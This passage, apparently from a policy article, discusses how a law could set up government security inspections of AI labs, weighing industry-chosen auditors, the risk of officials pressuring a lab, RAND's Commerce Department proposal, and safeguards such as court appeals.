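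This is a serious risk, but rejecting a law doesn't remove it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the White House accord, under which the companies choose their own auditors. A law would at least go through public debate, and other companies and independent experts could object to its requirements. The government needs the labs' technical knowledge to write a good standard, but it can take their advice and still choose the inspectors itself.

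The Anthropic dispute raises the opposite fear, that officials would use inspections to pressure a company they disagreed with. RAND's proposal reduces this risk by assigning inspections to the Commerce Department, which is not the labs' military customer. But the department isn't neutral either, since it decided in June which partners could regain access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the government restricted it.

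Congress could limit the inspectors' power in the law. For example, it could let them order changes only to fix a specific security weakness, require them to give written reasons, and allow a lab to appeal quickly to a court. It could also bar officials who negotiate contracts from seeing the findings. An order to move model weights off an insecure cluster would probably have to take effect during the appeal, because the weights could be stolen before the court ruled.
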